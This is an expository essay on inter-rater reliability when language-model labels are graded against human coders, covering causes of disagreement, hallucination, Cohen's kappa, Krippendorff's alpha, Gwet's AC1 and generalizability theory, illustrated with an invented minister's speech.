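# Model errors and defensible disagreement: what inter-rater reliability can show when AI outputs are graded against human coders

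## What can it mean when a model and a human coder disagree about a text?

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which people who judge the same material separately reach the same judgments. Psychologists, doctors and social scientists measure it when their data consist of human judgments, such as diagnoses, essay grades or the topics of news stories. In research on texts, the judgment is usually a label, and researchers call assigning these labels "coding". They now give some of this work to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They usually test a model by comparing its labels with the labels people gave to the same texts. A model and a person can disagree about a text without the model having done anything wrong, so it is questionable to count each difference as the model's mistake, as researchers tend to do.

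### How people code a text

Coders work on material such as newspaper editorials, television news, advertisements and public speeches (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007, *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*). A coder may judge how prominent a feature of a passage is, or how often something occurs in it, but the most basic judgment is which category the passage belongs to.

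Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether foreign ministers threaten neighbouring countries more often before elections. Nobody can count threats without deciding what a threat is, so the researcher writes a codebook, a set of written rules that define the categories and the conditions under which each applies. This one has two categories, "threat" and "no threat", and a single rule:

> Label a sentence "threat" if the speaker states or implies that the speaker's own side will harm another party unless that party changes its conduct.

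The researcher divides each speech into units, in this case single sentences, and gives them to several coders along with the codebook. A coder is a person or a model that assigns categories to texts by following the written rules. Human coders normally work separately. If they discussed the hard sentences first, their agreement might only reflect that discussion, and another team using only the codebook might not reproduce it. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that discussing the instructions or settling doubts by consensus makes agreement deceptively high.

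For most purposes, the researcher then needs one label per sentence, called the reference label. It may come from a single trusted coder, a majority vote, or adjudication, in which someone reviews the disputed sentences and decides which labels the text and the rules can justify. AI researchers often call it the gold label or the ground truth, though these terms overstate the certainty of a vote among three people. To test a model, the researcher has it label the same sentences using the same codebook, then compares its labels with the reference labels. An agreement coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, summarizes the comparison in one number that accounts for chance matches.

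### Five causes of the same mismatch

Take an invented speech. A foreign minister protests against a neighbouring country's blockade of a port. The neighbour heats its homes partly with gas from the minister's country and partly with coal that arrives through the blockaded port. One human coder and one model label the speech under the rule above. They agree on most of it and differ on five sentences:

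1. "Last spring their president threatened to close the border, and we kept our side open."
2. "I thank the dockworkers for their patience."
3. "If their navy stops one more of our ships, we will sink the vessel that does it."
4. "If the blockade goes on, our neighbours will have a cold winter."
5. "If the blockade goes on, we will end the fishing agreement."

In all five cases, the human coder, whose labels serve as the reference, chose "no threat" and the model chose "threat", so the rows look identical in a spreadsheet.

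The model misread the border sentence. The sentence mentions a threat, but the neighbour's president made it, and the rule covers only harm from the speaker's own side. This is a model error, meaning a label or statement from a model that the text and the codebook cannot justify.

The label on the dockworkers sentence is also a model error, but this time the model invented content and labelled the sentence to fit it. When asked for its evidence, the model quotes the minister as saying "our patience ends on Friday", which appears nowhere in the speech.

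The minister's sentence about sinking a ship is plainly a threat, but the human coder, who had already coded several hundred sentences that afternoon, pressed the wrong key. The model's label is correct, yet a test against the coder's mistaken reference label will count it as an error.

The sentence about the cold winter is harder to label. The minister may be hinting that the government will turn off the gas, which would make the sentence a threat, or pointing out that the blockade also holds up the neighbour's own coal, which would make it a forecast. Both labels are defensible readings, because careful coders could justify either one from the text and the codebook. Such sentences are common in ordinary speech. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the example of "Would you like some tea?", which can be a request for information or an offer. Researchers in language technology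 use the term human label variation for cases where people give the same text different but valid labels.

The minister's meaning in the sentence about the fishing agreement is clear, but the codebook has no rule on whether taking away a benefit counts as "harm". One coder therefore includes the loss of fishing rights, while another reserves the label for attacks and sanctions. The researcher can settle this and every similar sentence in the collection by adding a line to the codebook. For the sentence about the cold winter, a rule such as "when in doubt, choose no threat" would bring the coders to the same label, but the sentence would still have two meanings.

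According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), a comparison with human labels cannot distinguish between three possibilities: the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow several defensible interpretations. The five causes subdivide these possibilities. A model can be wrong through misreading or through invention, and each needs its own check. An ambiguous text and an incomplete codebook both allow more than one label, but the researcher can change only the codebook. Krippendorff similarly traces disagreement between coders to different interpretations of the documents, the instructions, or both.

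In real cases, unlike the invented ones, the causes of disagreement often overlap. A model can misread a sentence that was already ambiguous, and a tired coder can slip on a sentence that the codebook didn't cover. The distinction still matters because it affects what a researcher does next. A model's misreading might call for a better model or prompt, and a human slip for a correction to the reference label. If the disagreement comes from an ambiguous sentence, "correcting" either coder loses the fact that competent readers interpret the sentence in two ways.

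### Reliability, validity and accuracy

Reliability is the degree to which a coding procedure gives the same results when somebody repeats it or other coders apply it. Krippendorff distinguishes two tests of it. The test of stability is whether one coder assigns the same labels to the same documents a second time, which for a model means running the same prompt twice. The test of replicability is whether different coders, working independently from the same instructions, assign the same labels. Replicability is the more demanding test, since a coder who misunderstands the instructions in the same way each time will be perfectly stable. It also bears on a worry Hayes and Krippendorff raise at the start of their paper, that data from human judgment may record the quirks of particular coders rather than properties of the material that other people could recognise too.

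Validity is the degree to which the labels capture the concept they are meant to capture. A procedure can be reliable without being valid. Suppose we replace the rule about harm with a cruder one that labels a sentence "threat" if it contains the word "threat" or any form of "threaten". Every coder who can read will produce the same labels, today and next year, but they will label the border sentence a threat and miss the promise to sink a ship. The count of threats will be worthless despite perfect agreement. Nakamura and colleagues describe a tension that researchers cannot fully escape, because mechanical rules are easy to replicate but usually lose part of the concept, while rules that leave more to the reader's judgment keep more of the concept but reduce agreement.

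Coders can also all make the same mistake when applying a sensible rule. Suppose the minister closes with "We shall remember this at harvest time." Three foreign coders read this as a flowery goodbye and choose "no threat". In the minister's country it is the customary way to announce a reprisal, so all three are wrong despite agreeing completely. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare coders to witnesses. When witnesses contradict one another, it is hard to know what happened, so reliability is a precondition for showing validity. But two witnesses who share a prejudice can agree and both be mistaken.

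If a model knew an idiom that every human coder misread, it would disagree with the whole panel and be right. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for grading models, since human coders who agree may share a bias that comparing a model with their consensus cannot expose. When human coders disagree with each other, a model's disagreement with any one of them is equally consistent with coding badly and with coding differently but well.

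Krippendorff defines accuracy as the match between coded documents and a trusted standard. It would be the best evidence, but such standards rarely exist for the texts researchers want to code, and if a complete one did exist, there would be little reason to code the texts again. Artstein explains that researchers who lack a set of correct labels instead check whether the coding process is reliable, which is necessary but not sufficient for the labels to be correct.

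In AI evaluation, "accuracy" usually means the share of a model's labels that match the reference labels. This share measures how often the model is correct only if the reference labels are trustworthy. In the example of the threat to sink a ship, the reference label is not trustworthy, and in the cold winter example, no single label could serve as the standard.

### Hallucination as one kind of model error

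When a model's output departs from what people expected, they often call it a "hallucination". The word has two main senses, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the second grew out of the first. Researchers in machine translation first used it for translations that were detached from the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summaries adopted a similar sense. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) uses the word for content that is unfaithful to the source document, either because it distorts something in the document or because it adds something the document lacks. As people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word spread to statements that are simply untrue. A recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), keeps both senses and calls them faithfulness hallucination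 and factuality hallucination.

An output can be faithful to its source but factually wrong, or the reverse. Suppose a minister says that a blockade has lasted a hundred days, when it has lasted ninety. A model that writes "a hundred days" in its summary of the speech reports the source faithfully but gives the wrong length for the blockade. If it writes "ninety days" as the minister's figure, it gives the correct length but misreports the speech. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance what to check the output against. In coding, that is nearly always the text, so unfaithfulness to the text is the error that matters most.

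In either sense, hallucination is only one kind of model error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats it as a special case of error, the plausible falsehood, and the grading rules of *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, separate generating an unsupported fact from other incorrect output. The made-up quotation about patience ending on Friday is a clear hallucination. The misread border sentence is less clear, because the model attached the wrong label to words that are in the text. Whether that counts as hallucination depends on the definition, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes a literature that applies the word to many different failures, often without defining it. A disputed inference is different from both. If the model explains its label on the cold winter by writing that the minister is hinting at a gas cut-off, a reader can reject that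 interpretation without accusing the model of making anything up.

All of this depends on the model having written something a reader can check. A bare category label contains no name, date or quotation to check. The label "threat" means only that the sentence meets the rule. It can be wrong, but a reader can't tell from the label alone whether the model misread the sentence or made up another. Fabrication usually shows only in the evidence or reasons the model gives for its label.

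Some researchers therefore ask the model for evidence as well as a label. In an interview study in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026), which presents a tool for coding with language models, the model had to mark each topic "Present" or "Absent" and quote supporting passages, which a person can then search for in the transcript. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) responds to the charge that models fabricate quotations by looking up a sample of them in the original data. Such a check can confirm that the minister said "a cold winter", but it can't settle whether the phrase was a threat.

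A model can also fabricate evidence for a correct label. Suppose the model correctly labels the promise to sink a ship a "threat" but supports the label with a sentence the minister never spoke. If the human coder had not mislabeled the promise, the two labels would match, and the case would count as a success in the comparison.

An agreement score is calculated only from the labels, without the quotations, the reasons for the labels, the wording of the sentence, or the gaps in the codebook. Which of the five causes of disagreement can we identify from such a score: the model misread the text, the model invented something, the human coder made a mistake, the text has two readings, or the codebook doesn't settle the case?

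## How do kappa and alpha turn agreement into a number?

An agreement score begins as a table of counts. Suppose a person and a model each label 100 sentences from speeches that foreign ministers gave during a border crisis, using the codebook with the two categories "threat" and "no threat". Each sentence falls into one of four cells:

| Crisis speeches | Model: threat | Model: no threat | Total |
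|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: threat** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Human: no threat** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Kappa and alpha both need only these four counts.

### Cohen's kappa

The coders match on 80 of the 100 sentences, so observed agreement is 0.80. Some of those matches may be luck. When there are only two categories, two coders who have no idea how to label a sentence and pick arbitrarily will still often agree. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from the statistician Kilem Gwet's handbook on the subject, points out that such a match is no evidence that the coders have mastered the rules.

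In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed estimating the lucky matches from how often each coder uses each label. The human chose "threat" for half the sentences, and so did the model. If the model had handed out its labels without looking at the sentences, both coders would have said "threat" on 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 of them, and both would have said "no threat" on another 0.25. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.50. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually filled:

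> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the crisis speeches, that gives (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Kappa is 1 when coders match on everything, 0 when they match exactly as often as their label frequencies predict, and negative when they match less often than that. Cohen described kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration".

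That description is a little generous, because nobody observes chance agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) stresses that the figure depends on a particular model of how coders would assign labels without any real agreement. AgreeStat objects that multiplying the two frequencies gives the probability of a match only if the coders' labels are independent, which they aren't when two people read the same sentences with any care. The 0.50 is therefore the agreement expected from an imaginary pair of coders who ignored the text, and it doesn't mean that the real coders matched on 50 of the sentences by luck.

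### Krippendorff's alpha and the related coefficients

Alpha counts disagreements instead of matches:

> alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) finds the expected disagreement by pooling all the labels, regardless of who gave them. The crisis speeches produced 200 labels, 100 of each kind. Two labels drawn at random from this pool have a 100/199 probability of differing, or about 0.503. The coders differed on 0.20 of the sentences, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.503 = 0.602.

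Scott's pi, from 1955, uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two coders' pooled labels. It averages each category's frequency across the coders, squares each average, and adds up the squares. For two coders and unordered categories, alpha is pi with a small-sample adjustment that shrinks as the number of texts grows. Pi equals kappa on the crisis speeches because the coders used "threat" equally often.

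Kappa and alpha differ more when one coder uses a label more often than the other. Suppose the model labels "threat" too readily, so that all 20 disagreements are sentences that only the model called threats. The model now labels 60 sentences as threats and the human labels 40. Observed agreement is still 0.80, pi is still 0.60 and alpha is still 0.602. But kappa's chance agreement falls to 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.48, which raises kappa to 0.62. Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa partly because a systematic difference between coders is evidence of unreliability, yet it can raise the score, as it does here. Cohen, by contrast, objected that Scott's pooling assumes all coders have the same inclination towards each category. The example also contradicts *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures that describes alpha for two coders with complete data as equivalent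 to Cohen's kappa. A gap of 0.02 will rarely change anyone's conclusion, however.

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to more than two coders, provided every text gets the same number of labels. Despite its name, it generalizes Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Weighted kappa is for ordered scales and gives partial credit for near misses, with a penalty proportional to either the distance between the two ratings or the square of that distance. Alpha can handle multiple coders and give the same kind of partial credit, and it also works when some labels are missing.

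The choice of weights can change the result a great deal. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five coders rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. For the same ratings, alpha is 0.48 if the steps count as unrelated categories and 0.76 if they count as ranks, because most of the disagreements were only one step apart. The researcher has to decide how much a one-step difference matters before interpreting either number.

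### Why kappa can fall when agreement rises

Now the same two coders label 100 sentences from routine speeches, in which ministers seldom threaten anyone:

| Routine speeches | Model: threat | Model: no threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: threat** | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **Human: no threat** | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| **Total** | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The coders disagree on half as many sentences as before, so observed agreement rises to 0.90. Chance agreement rises much further, to 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. Alpha is 0.24.

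Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect in 1990, and researchers now call it the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox. *Whose Safety?* (2026) explains that when one label dominates, expected chance agreement is high, and kappa falls even if the coders rarely disagree. The effect is larger when kappa's denominator, 1 minus expected chance agreement, is smaller. The denominator is 0.50 for the crisis speeches, so each disagreement lowers kappa by 0.02. For the routine speeches it is only 0.13, and each disagreement lowers kappa by nearly 0.08.

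Whether this is a fault depends on what the researcher wants from the labels. Someone looking for threats should worry about the routine speeches, because the human and the model each found seven threats but agreed on only two of them. Two coders who each find seven threats in 100 sentences must agree on at least 86 sentences, even if they never pick the same threat, so an agreement of 0.90 is close to the lowest possible. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) defends kappa with a similar example, in which two raters who each give 90% of cases the same label must agree on at least 80%.

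The prevalence problem does make it risky to compare kappas across collections. Suppose two coders each mislabel one sentence in ten, independently of each other and of what the sentence says. Their raw agreement will be about 0.82 in any collection, but their kappa will be about 0.64 if half the sentences are threats and about 0.25 if one in twenty is.

### A coder who gives every text the same label

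Suppose another model labels all 100 routine sentences "no threat". It matches the human on 93 of them, more than the model that found two of the human's threats. Chance agreement is 0 × 0.07 + 1 × 0.93 = 0.93, the same as the observed agreement, so the numerator is zero and so is kappa.

When one coder gives every text the same label, observed agreement is the share of texts to which the other coder also gave that label. Chance agreement is the same share, so kappa is zero whether observed agreement is 0.51 or 0.99. If both coders give every text the same label, chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. *Whose Safety?* reports kappa as undefined for a set of papers that all had the same label by design.

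Constant labels occur in real studies. In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) had four models from 2025 label 263 comments that computer science students had written about code with possible security flaws. GPT-5 labeled every comment as mentioning the name of a variable or method, and its kappa for that category was 0.00, compared with 0.98 for the human annotators and their reviewers.

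In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, two people checked samples of a system's output and judged most of it correct. On some samples, one of them chose the dominant label every time, and kappa was 0.000, even though that person may have been right every time. A kappa of zero means that one coder's labels don't track the other's from text to text. That is a serious problem if the texts call for different labels, but it is unremarkable if nearly all of them call for the same one.

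### Gwet's AC1

Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 to address the prevalence problem. It has the same form as kappa but models chance differently. Kappa's chance term is the agreement expected if coders labeled every text without regard to its content. Gwet instead assumes that coders guess on only some texts, as if flipping a fair coin, and treats an even split between the labels as a hint that they guessed often. With two categories, AC1's chance term is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of texts put in one category, averaged across coders.

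For the crisis speeches, AC1's chance-agreement term is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa. For the routine speeches, the term is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.13 and AC1 is 0.89.

Some researchers have adopted AC1 for this behaviour. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) replaces kappa with AC1, on the ground that kappa would collapse towards zero on its lopsided data if the models made any mistakes. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet himself, argued for AC1 using psychiatric diagnoses of 67 patients.

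Vach and Gerke object that 2 × p × (1 − p) is the probability that two independent coders with the same label frequencies *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given level of agreement it rises as one label becomes more dominant. It can come close to 1 even when there is no association between the coders. The lazy model, which labels every routine sentence "no threat", gets an AC1 of 0.92 and scores higher than the model that found two threats. This seems to rule out AC1 for a researcher who is looking for the rare category.

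The best evidence for AC1 comes from an experiment by Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. They had over 300 people judge the lengths of bars online, and assembled the judgments into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings. Because they knew the right answers, they could estimate how many matches were lucky and subtract them to get a "true" reliability, which averaged 0.56. AC1 averaged 0.60 and kappa only 0.24. In the most lopsided sessions, kappa averaged 0.04 although true reliability was still 0.56. Percent agreement was 13 points too high on average, but it tracked differences between sessions better than any of the corrected coefficients.

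This is a serious result against kappa, but I would not carry it straight over to text.

In the experiment, people who couldn't tell which of two bars was longer had to guess, which is close to the coin flip that Gwet's formula assumes. But a coder who takes "our neighbours will have a cold winter" for a threat has usually interpreted the sentence, not guessed. Printing the four counts beside any coefficient lets readers see the two threats that both coders marked.

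### The same number as accuracy

If the human's labels are treated as correct, the 80 matches in the crisis speeches become the model's right answers, and observed agreement becomes its accuracy. Chance agreement becomes the accuracy expected if the model assigned the same number of each label at random. Kappa measures how far the model gets from that baseline towards a perfect score. Weather forecasters call this measure the Heidke skill score, and Camporese and colleagues call it chance-corrected accuracy. In their study, GPT-5 had an average accuracy of 0.74 and a kappa of 0.26, while the best model, Qwen3-Max, had 0.86 and 0.61.

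Kappa is the same whether we declare the human correct, the model correct, or neither, but our interpretation of the disagreements changes. Take the model that labelled "threat" too readily, with 60 threats to the human's 40 and a kappa of 0.62. If the human is right, the model caught every threat and raised 20 false alarms. If the model is right, the human missed a third of the threats.

Alpha has the same double use: Krippendorff lists both reproducibility and accuracy among the things it can measure.

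Camporese and colleagues also rename the ranges of kappa for judging whether a model can replace a human, and they label everything below zero "Hallucinate", meaning worse than random guessing. The name is unfortunate because a negative kappa means only that two coders matched less often than expected from their label frequencies, which can happen without either of them inventing anything. For example, Vach and Gerke describe two raters who agree on 80% of cases but never assign a rare label to the same case, and their kappa is −0.11.

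### Verbal bands and cut-offs

Most papers translate kappa into words with a scale from Richard Landis and Gary Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977), which illustrates its statistical methods with an example from clinical diagnosis. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

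The boundaries are not based on the consequences of a wrong label. In 1991, Douglas Altman kept nearly the same boundaries but called 0.61 to 0.80 "good" and the lowest band "poor". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prefers Altman's wording, because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true, but warns that neither version helps much with the clinical meaning of an assessment. Because kappa depends on prevalence, the two imaginary coders who each mislabel one sentence in ten have "substantial" agreement where threats are common and "fair" agreement where they are rare. Vach and Gerke add that nobody should apply the bands to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa, though many authors do.

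Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. Content analysts who follow them rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. They would discard the crisis speeches, whose agreement is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale. The cut-offs are based on the idea that the minimum should rise with the seriousness of the consequences of a mistaken conclusion. That is a good argument for choosing a threshold to suit each study, but it doesn't justify the specific values of 0.667 and 0.800. James notes that the verbal thresholds are not universally accepted and describes a proposal to replace fixed cut-offs with benchmarks from repeated coding.

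### How much 100 texts can show

Even a well-chosen threshold is hard to apply to a small sample. A different 100 sentences from the same ministers would give a different kappa, and a confidence interval shows roughly how different. By the standard large-sample formula, the 95% interval for the crisis speeches runs from 0.44 to 0.76, which covers most of "moderate" and most of "substantial". For the routine speeches it runs from about −0.09 to 0.56, and even that is rough because it depends so heavily on the two sentences that both coders labelled as threats. Both coders labelled 88 sentences "no threat". If they had both labelled one of those as a threat instead, kappa would have been 0.32 rather than 0.23, with no change in raw agreement.

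Higher scores are uncertain too. An example from the R statistical software project has 100 cases in three categories and a kappa of 0.80, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.91.

Hayes and Krippendorff get an interval for alpha by drawing new samples from the coders' pairs of ratings 10,000 times and recalculating alpha each time. For the 40 newspaper articles, alpha is 0.76 and the interval is 0.71 to 0.81. The same method gives the chance that the true alpha is below a chosen minimum, which is about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because an article rated by all five coders supplies ten pairs, and pairs from the same article are not independent.

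Precise estimates need large samples because the interval narrows only with the square root of the sample size. Estimating agreement on the crisis speeches to within 0.05 either way would take about 1,000 sentences, each of which a person would have to label.

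## How do content analysis and psychometrics explain disagreement between coders?

Even a precise agreement score doesn't explain why coders differed. Content analysts, who turn texts into data by coding them, look for the reason in the codebook, the coders' preparation and the kind of meaning being coded. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, build statistical models that divide the variation in ratings among its sources. These models can show whether a difference between coders is stable and where it comes from, but it is harder to determine whether the unusual reading is correct.

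### Readers bring meaning to a text

*Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in Krippendorff's account of content analysis, words evoke concepts that a reader already has, and the reader infers the rest. Two people can therefore always understand the same text differently, and so can one person on different days.

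For Krippendorff, agreement between coders is evidence that the procedure is replicable. If meaning depends on readers, agreement can't prove that the coders found the one meaning in the text. He defines reliability for a particular group of readers, as the degree to which "members of a designated community concur" on how to read or use a text (quoted in McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019, *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*).

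The choice of coders matters a great deal on this view. Krippendorff wants their qualifications to be common enough that a researcher could replace any of them. He also wants enough coders to reflect the variety of people who will have to understand the data, so two may be too few. For example, three foreign coders who all miss a local idiom would be poorly suited to a study of how a minister's compatriots understood what the minister said.

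He also describes an ideal that few codebooks reach, in which an analyst could use the instructions to work back from a label to what it represents. The codebook for threats falls short of this ideal on the sentence about ending the fishing agreement. It has no rule on withdrawn benefits, so someone who sees only the label "threat" can't know whether it includes such sentences.

### Random and systematic disagreement

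People make errors that mechanical measuring devices typically don't. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (Krippendorff, 2008) divides the resulting disagreements into two kinds. Random disagreement has no pattern and can result from pressing the wrong key or filling in the wrong row of a spreadsheet, even when no one guessed. Systematic disagreement has a pattern, as when one coder interprets every hint as a threat. Most reliability measures combine the two, so Krippendorff proposes separate measures to use alongside alpha.

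The two versions of the crisis speeches show that alpha does not capture the direction of disagreement. Both versions had the same alpha, but the 20 disagreements split evenly in one, while in the other the model alone chose "threat" all 20 times. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, all 20 would go the same way about twice in a million tries, so the model almost certainly has a lower threshold for "threat".

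An even split is harder to interpret. The human might count withdrawn benefits as harm, while the model counts threats that the speaker merely reports. Both patterns would be systematic, but with ten sentences of each sort, they would cancel out in the totals.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated how each kind of disagreement affects machine learning. They generated 3,000 cases with known correct labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the cases, using the corrupted labels, and scored it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels.

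When the imitation coder made random mistakes, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the coder's labels, because the mistakes had no pattern for it to learn and some of its right answers were counted as wrong when they were compared with the coder's mistakes. When the coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, which inflated its score on the ordinary test against the coder's labels. If the real relationship in the data was very strong, this inflation occurred only when kappa was below about 0.55, but if the relationship was weak, it could occur at a kappa above 0.8, which many researchers in the field treated as safe.

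Reidsma and Carletta suggest detecting such patterns by taking only the cases on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. The test can't work with two categories, because a "threat" from one coder always means a "no threat" from the other. Even with more categories, excluding the cases where coders agree creates some association by itself, so a researcher needs to compare the result with an adjusted baseline.

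### The usual remedies and what they cost

When agreement is low, researchers usually retrain the coders, rewrite the codebook or bring in an adjudicator. Retraining makes sense if a coder has misunderstood a clear rule, and rewriting if the rule has a gap. Adjudication supplies a final label for each disputed text but doesn't change the procedure, so a new team with the same codebook would probably disagree about the same texts.

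Discussion between coders inflates agreement, and training can too if nobody writes down what the coders learned. Krippendorff therefore accepts preparatory training only if the researcher can communicate it to others.

How much these remedies help depends on what the coders are looking for. Potter and Levine-Donnerstein (1999) distinguish manifest content, which is on the surface of a text, from latent content, which the coder has to infer. They divide latent content into pattern content, which a coder recognises by combining several cues, and projective content, which depends more on the coder's own idea of the concept. In a minister's speech, the word "navy" is manifest. An ultimatum is a pattern of a demand, a deadline and a consequence, while how menacing the speech sounds is projective.

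Coders agree most easily about manifest content, such as whether a text contains the word "navy", because the coding rule leaves them little to decide. They may differ over whether "before the harvest" is a deadline, and they will differ more over whether a passage is menacing. Potter and Levine-Donnerstein conclude that researchers should think about reliability and validity differently for each kind of content. A single minimum reliability score for all kinds would favour studies that count words.

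Baden and colleagues looked for references to conspiracy theories in comments on news sites. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, one reader of an Israeli site asked whether it wasn't strange that the doctors and nurses had not yet caught the virus and died. The comment hints at a hidden explanation but doesn't give one. Only a tiny fraction of the comments were unambiguous, so a codebook limited to explicit claims would have missed nearly everything of interest. The researchers could instead have told coders to read as a paranoid person would, or as a mainstream reader would. Either instruction might raise agreement, but the coders would then be recording how an imagined reader interprets the comments.

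A rule can also create agreement by settling an arbitrary choice. During the 2020 US election campaign, the politician Stacey Abrams wrote that Donald Trump "will likely not win". Baden and colleagues could accurately record this prediction as either a likely defeat or an unlikely victory. They told coders to attach the "not" to the probability, which made the prediction an unlikely victory. But under this rule, a small change of wording can give the same prediction a different code.

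They call these differences interchangeability and distinguish them from ambiguity, where the text gives too little information, and polysemy, where it has several meanings. The campaign slogan "It's the economy, stupid" is about both economics and politics, so a codebook that allows only one topic forces coders to leave out the other.

All three can produce what Baden and colleagues call valid disagreement, which recurs on the same texts when different people code them. A researcher can look for it by having many people code each text and estimating how much of the disagreement depends on the text. Baden and colleagues propose subtracting this part from the observed disagreement before judging reliability.

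That subtraction seems to count too much disagreement as defensible. Suppose half of all coders know the minister's idiom about harvest time and the other half don't. Every new panel will split over the sentence, but one of the readings is mistaken. Repeated disagreement shows that something about the text divides readers, but someone still has to check whether both readings are defensible.

### Generalizability theory

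Classical test theory, the older approach in psychometrics, treats an observed score as a true score plus a single random error. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, allows researchers to divide that error among several sources. Applied to coding, it treats each label as a sum:

> label = overall average + text effect + coder effect + text-by-coder effect + momentary error

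The text effect reflects that some sentences are more threatening than others. The coder effect is a coder's general tendency to choose "threat". The text-by-coder effect is a coder's reaction to a particular sentence, beyond what the other effects predict. Momentary error covers slips. If these effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, and a researcher can estimate how much each one contributes.

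The last two terms, the interaction and the error, are difficult to separate. Verhelst (2004) explains in *Generalizability Theory* that with only one observation for each combination, an analyst can estimate only their sum, usually called the residual. If two coders each label every sentence once, the analyst can't tell a coder's settled view of a sentence from an accidental mislabel.

Suppose instead that they label four sentences from the minister's speech three times, with a few weeks between passes:

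| Sentence | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| "We will sink the vessel" | threat, threat, threat | threat, threat, threat |
| "I thank the dockworkers" | threat, no threat, no threat | no threat, no threat, no threat |
| "Our neighbours will have a cold winter" | threat, threat, threat | no threat, no threat, no threat |
| "Their president threatened to close the border" | threat, threat, threat | no threat, no threat, no threat |

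After the first pass, the coders disagree about three sentences, and all three disagreements look the same. The later passes show that A's label for the dockworkers was a slip, but A repeats the other two unusual labels every time.

The variances show the same thing. With "threat" coded as 1 and "no threat" as 0, the first pass alone gives a residual variance of 0.125, which can't be divided further. The three passes together give separate variances of 0.111 for the text-by-coder effect and 0.042 for momentary error. The calculation is the same for 4,000 sentences, but four are far too few for a real estimate.

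Coder A is equally consistent about the cold winter and the border, but only the reading of the cold winter is defensible. The analysis includes both in the text-by-coder effect, because a mistake that a coder makes consistently produces the same statistical pattern as a consistent, defensible reading.

Psychometricians count momentary influences on a score as measurement error, but not constant ones. Verhelst gives the example of a student who always takes tests in a noisy school. If the noise lowers the student's results every time, it lowers the "true" score and isn't measurement error. Likewise, a model that misreads a sentence the same way on every run has no momentary error. Human coders may remember their earlier labels and repeat them, which makes them look more stable than they are.

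### What the variance estimates can and cannot reveal

Knowing the main source of variation can save a researcher from fixing the wrong thing. In *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, Bayerl and Paul (2007) reanalysed agreement figures from four teams that had transcribed speech sounds. Agreement averaged 89% for broad transcriptions and 64% for narrow ones. The level of detail in the transcription explained 34% of the variance, while differences between the teams explained only 0.4%, so more training for a particular team would have achieved little. Bayerl and Paul recommend first using kappa to estimate how much disagreement there is, then generalizability theory to find its sources.

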